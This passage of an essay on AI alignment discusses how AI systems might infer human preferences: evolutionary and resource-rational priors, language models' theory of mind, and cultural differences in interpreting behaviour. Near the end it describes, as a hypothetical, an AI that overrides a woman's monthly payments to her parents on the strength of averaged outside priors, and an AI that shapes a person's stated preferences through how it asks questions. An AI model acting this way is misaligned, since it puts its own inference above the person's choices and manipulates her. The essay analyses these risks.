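Evolution could supply a prior that doesn't depend on how people judge one another. One reader of Armstrong's essay suggests applying this prior to the agent with three buttons. If pressing X lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness, X has probably damaged the agent, and its behaviour before the press is the better guide to what it wants. If pressing X doesn't affect fitness, it has only changed what the agent wants.

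This rule handles heroin well, since addiction reduces people's chances of surviving and raising children. But contraception also lowers fitness, and the same rule would treat a couple who start using it as damaged. Armstrong and Mindermann say that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. Evolution favoured appetites, affections and fears that led people to have surviving descendants, and people act on them even when they no longer have that effect.

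A more promising approach looks at what evolution had to work with. Brains are slow, and thinking takes time and effort that a person could spend on something else. The theory of resource rationality, which *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) traces back to Herbert Simon's work, says that people make good use of limited mental resources. A resource-rational person chooses the method of deciding, h, that gives the best result after subtracting the cost of using it:

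$$\max_h \; \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid h\big] - \text{cost}(h)$$

Suppose a man orders the same bad lunch every day at a café where the menu changes daily. Reading the menu takes effort, which he counts as a loss of 0.3 units of utility. He thinks there is a 20% chance of finding a dish 1 unit better than his usual one, so he expects to gain only 0.2 from reading and doesn't bother. An observer who ignored the effort would conclude that the usual dish was his favourite, when his choice shows only that he doesn't expect much from the rest of the menu. An AI system might help him by reading it for him.

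Unlike a list of named biases, the theory applies to situations nobody has studied. Given a new decision and an estimate of how much effort thinking takes, a researcher can work out which shortcuts a person would probably take. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends building knowledge of human mental limits into the prior for this reason, and suggests that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem where a preference for simplicity didn't. It also proposes giving more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. If the woman considers heroin for a week and refuses it, but would take a second dose within minutes of being offered one, her refusal gets more weight.

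Resource rationality excludes the anti-rational planner because nobody would use scarce mental effort to find the worst option. Like the better-than-chance assumption, it rules that planner out by assumption, but it also predicts where mistakes occur. They should be common when thinking takes a lot of effort and the stakes are low, and rare when the right choice is obvious and matters a great deal. Kosoy's score for goal-directedness lacks this kind of information.

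But resource rationality doesn't exclude the reward for following one's own policy. Doing whatever one does anyway takes no thought, so a person with that reward function would be using their resources perfectly. To rule it out, an observer also needs a prior over reward functions. The observer could also choose the wrong penalties for effort. An observer who is free to set the penalty for reading the menu at 0.3 is also free to set it at 3, or to assume that the forgetful typist finds writing down a password almost unbearable. Measuring how long people take over different decisions would help to limit such assumptions.

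Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a version in which people's biases were the best use of limited brains in their ancestors' environments. They expect this to be extremely hard to carry out, and object again that it attributes evolution's goals to people. That objection applies fully here. A craving for doughnuts might have been an efficient way for our ancestors to get enough calories, but we can't infer from this whether Alice wants the doughnut she stops for on her way to the vegetarian café. The objection is weaker if we assume that people use their limited brains to pursue their own goals, but then we need to know those goals before we can say which shortcuts serve them well.

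### What language models have picked up

Language models are trained on a great deal of what people have written about each other, so they might already contain a prior over human minds. Liu and colleagues compared it with the one people have. They first asked five language models to predict people's choices in the gambling problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option that pays more on average, but at only 0.61 with what people chose. When asked to predict how monkeys would choose, it predicted less rational behaviour, which was closer to the human choices.

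They then gave the models Jern and colleagues' 47 choices. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks, both higher than its correlation with the rational models. It therefore seems to have learned something about how people interpret each other that those models leave out. It also tends to overestimate how rational people are, as people themselves do. These results are encouraging if the goal is for an AI system to interpret people as other people do, but less so if the goal is for its interpretations to be true.

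Liu and colleagues ran their inference experiments in the spring of 2024, on models that companies have since replaced, and later studies have had mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave two ChatGPT models the age, gender, education and income of real participants and asked them to predict each participant's choices among lotteries. Both models predicted more risk-averse choices than the participants made, though the predictions of the reasoning model, o1-mini, were closer than GPT-4o's.

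*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) raises a different worry. In the study, GPT-4o inferred what characters believed and wanted in two settings with the same underlying structure, one about food in containers and one about films. Its inferences about beliefs in one setting predicted those in the other, with a correlation of 0.78, but its inferences about the other mental states, including desires, didn't do so reliably. If this is also true of newer models, a system that used one as its prior might attribute different desires to a person depending on whether the story was about food or films.

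Other studies examine the models' own choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested leading models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that in strategic games, models tend to be fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the choices that game theory recommends.

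Similar choices can also have different causes. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a more expensive one. According to the theory they were testing, people who think of a purchase as a treat pay more attention to quality and less to price, and therefore buy the more expensive product. Hints that the purchase was a treat made every model more likely to choose the premium product. But the model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and hint. In 12%, both changed in the opposite direction. So anyone who used these models as stand-ins for people would often get the right choice for the wrong reason. These results don't directly show what the models believe about people, since a model could understand how people choose without choosing that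 way itself.

The reason for a choice matters because it determines what else the person would want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that the usual way of learning reward functions obscures this reason, because it records that someone values an outcome but not why. It also confuses reward in the psychological sense with everything that makes an outcome valuable to a person. Most of us have firm ideas about which reasons are likely. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student liked the small classes, and we don't consider that Brown comes first alphabetically, but nothing in a standard reward-learning algorithm rules that explanation out.

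Wojtowicz and colleagues found that language models' verbal explanations of choices reflect these ideas, and used this to build a prior. They gave a language model many pairs of options and asked for reasons to choose each one. They then reduced these reasons to 10 or 15 themes, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. Each option was represented by 4,096 numbers, and they found the direction in that space that corresponded to each theme. An algorithm could then explain a person's choices using only those themes. This restriction made its predictions of new choices more accurate in experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Letting participants correct its conclusions about them could improve the predictions further.

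This is a practical way of excluding arbitrary preferences, at least those that no one would think of mentioning. It does little about anti-rational ones. The algorithm still uses a Boltzmann model, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want. The researchers judged it by how well it predicted choices and whether participants agreed with its description of them, which are sensible tests, but any compatible pair would pass them.

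### Whose judgement?

All these priors depend partly on somebody's judgement about what is reasonable, and people's judgements differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller (1984), who compared how Americans and Indians explained the same kinds of behaviour. Adult Americans referred more often to a person's character, and Indians more often to the circumstances. Miller attributed this to different ideas of what a person is, not to differences in knowledge or thinking ability. An observer who attributes an action to character can infer something from it about what the person wants, while one who attributes it to circumstances may be able to infer very little.

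Suppose a woman sends half her salary to her parents every month. One observer assigns 90% probability to the view that she wants to support them and 10% to the view that family pressure overrides her wishes. A second observer assigns 30% and 70%. If the two views make the same predictions about everything she does, watching her for ten years will leave both observers' probabilities unchanged.

Suppose each payment is worth 1 to her if she wants to make it and −1 if she doesn't. A payment is then worth 0.8 on average under the first observer's prior and −0.4 under the second's. An AI system that gave the two priors equal weight would value a payment at 0.2 and help her to send the money. If it instead averaged the priors of three people who thought like the second observer and one who thought like the first, it would get −0.1 and try to stop her, even though nothing about her had changed.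 A language model in effect combines the priors of everyone whose writing it was trained on, in proportions that nobody chose with her in mind.

Some priors are better than others. People's priors vary most where desire mixes with duty, habit or temptation. Miller's participants disagreed about why people did things, but it is hard to imagine any of them concluding that a man who eats lunch every day is trying to starve. An AI system could therefore firmly adopt the assumptions nearly everyone shares and stay uncertain about the rest. Uncertainty has a drawback too, because the system must still decide what to do about the woman's payments each month, even if it decides to leave them alone.

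Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have blind spots about their own biases, so the woman's own opinion may mislead too, even if it seems a better guide than a panel's. In their view, an account of what someone wants also reflects the culture and personality of whoever gives it, and how the question was put to them that day. If she says in January that she loves supporting her parents and in March that she feels trapped, her answers may depend on which questions came first. An AI system that chooses how to ask her can then partly determine what she says, much as the system in the override model can choose Rᵃ.
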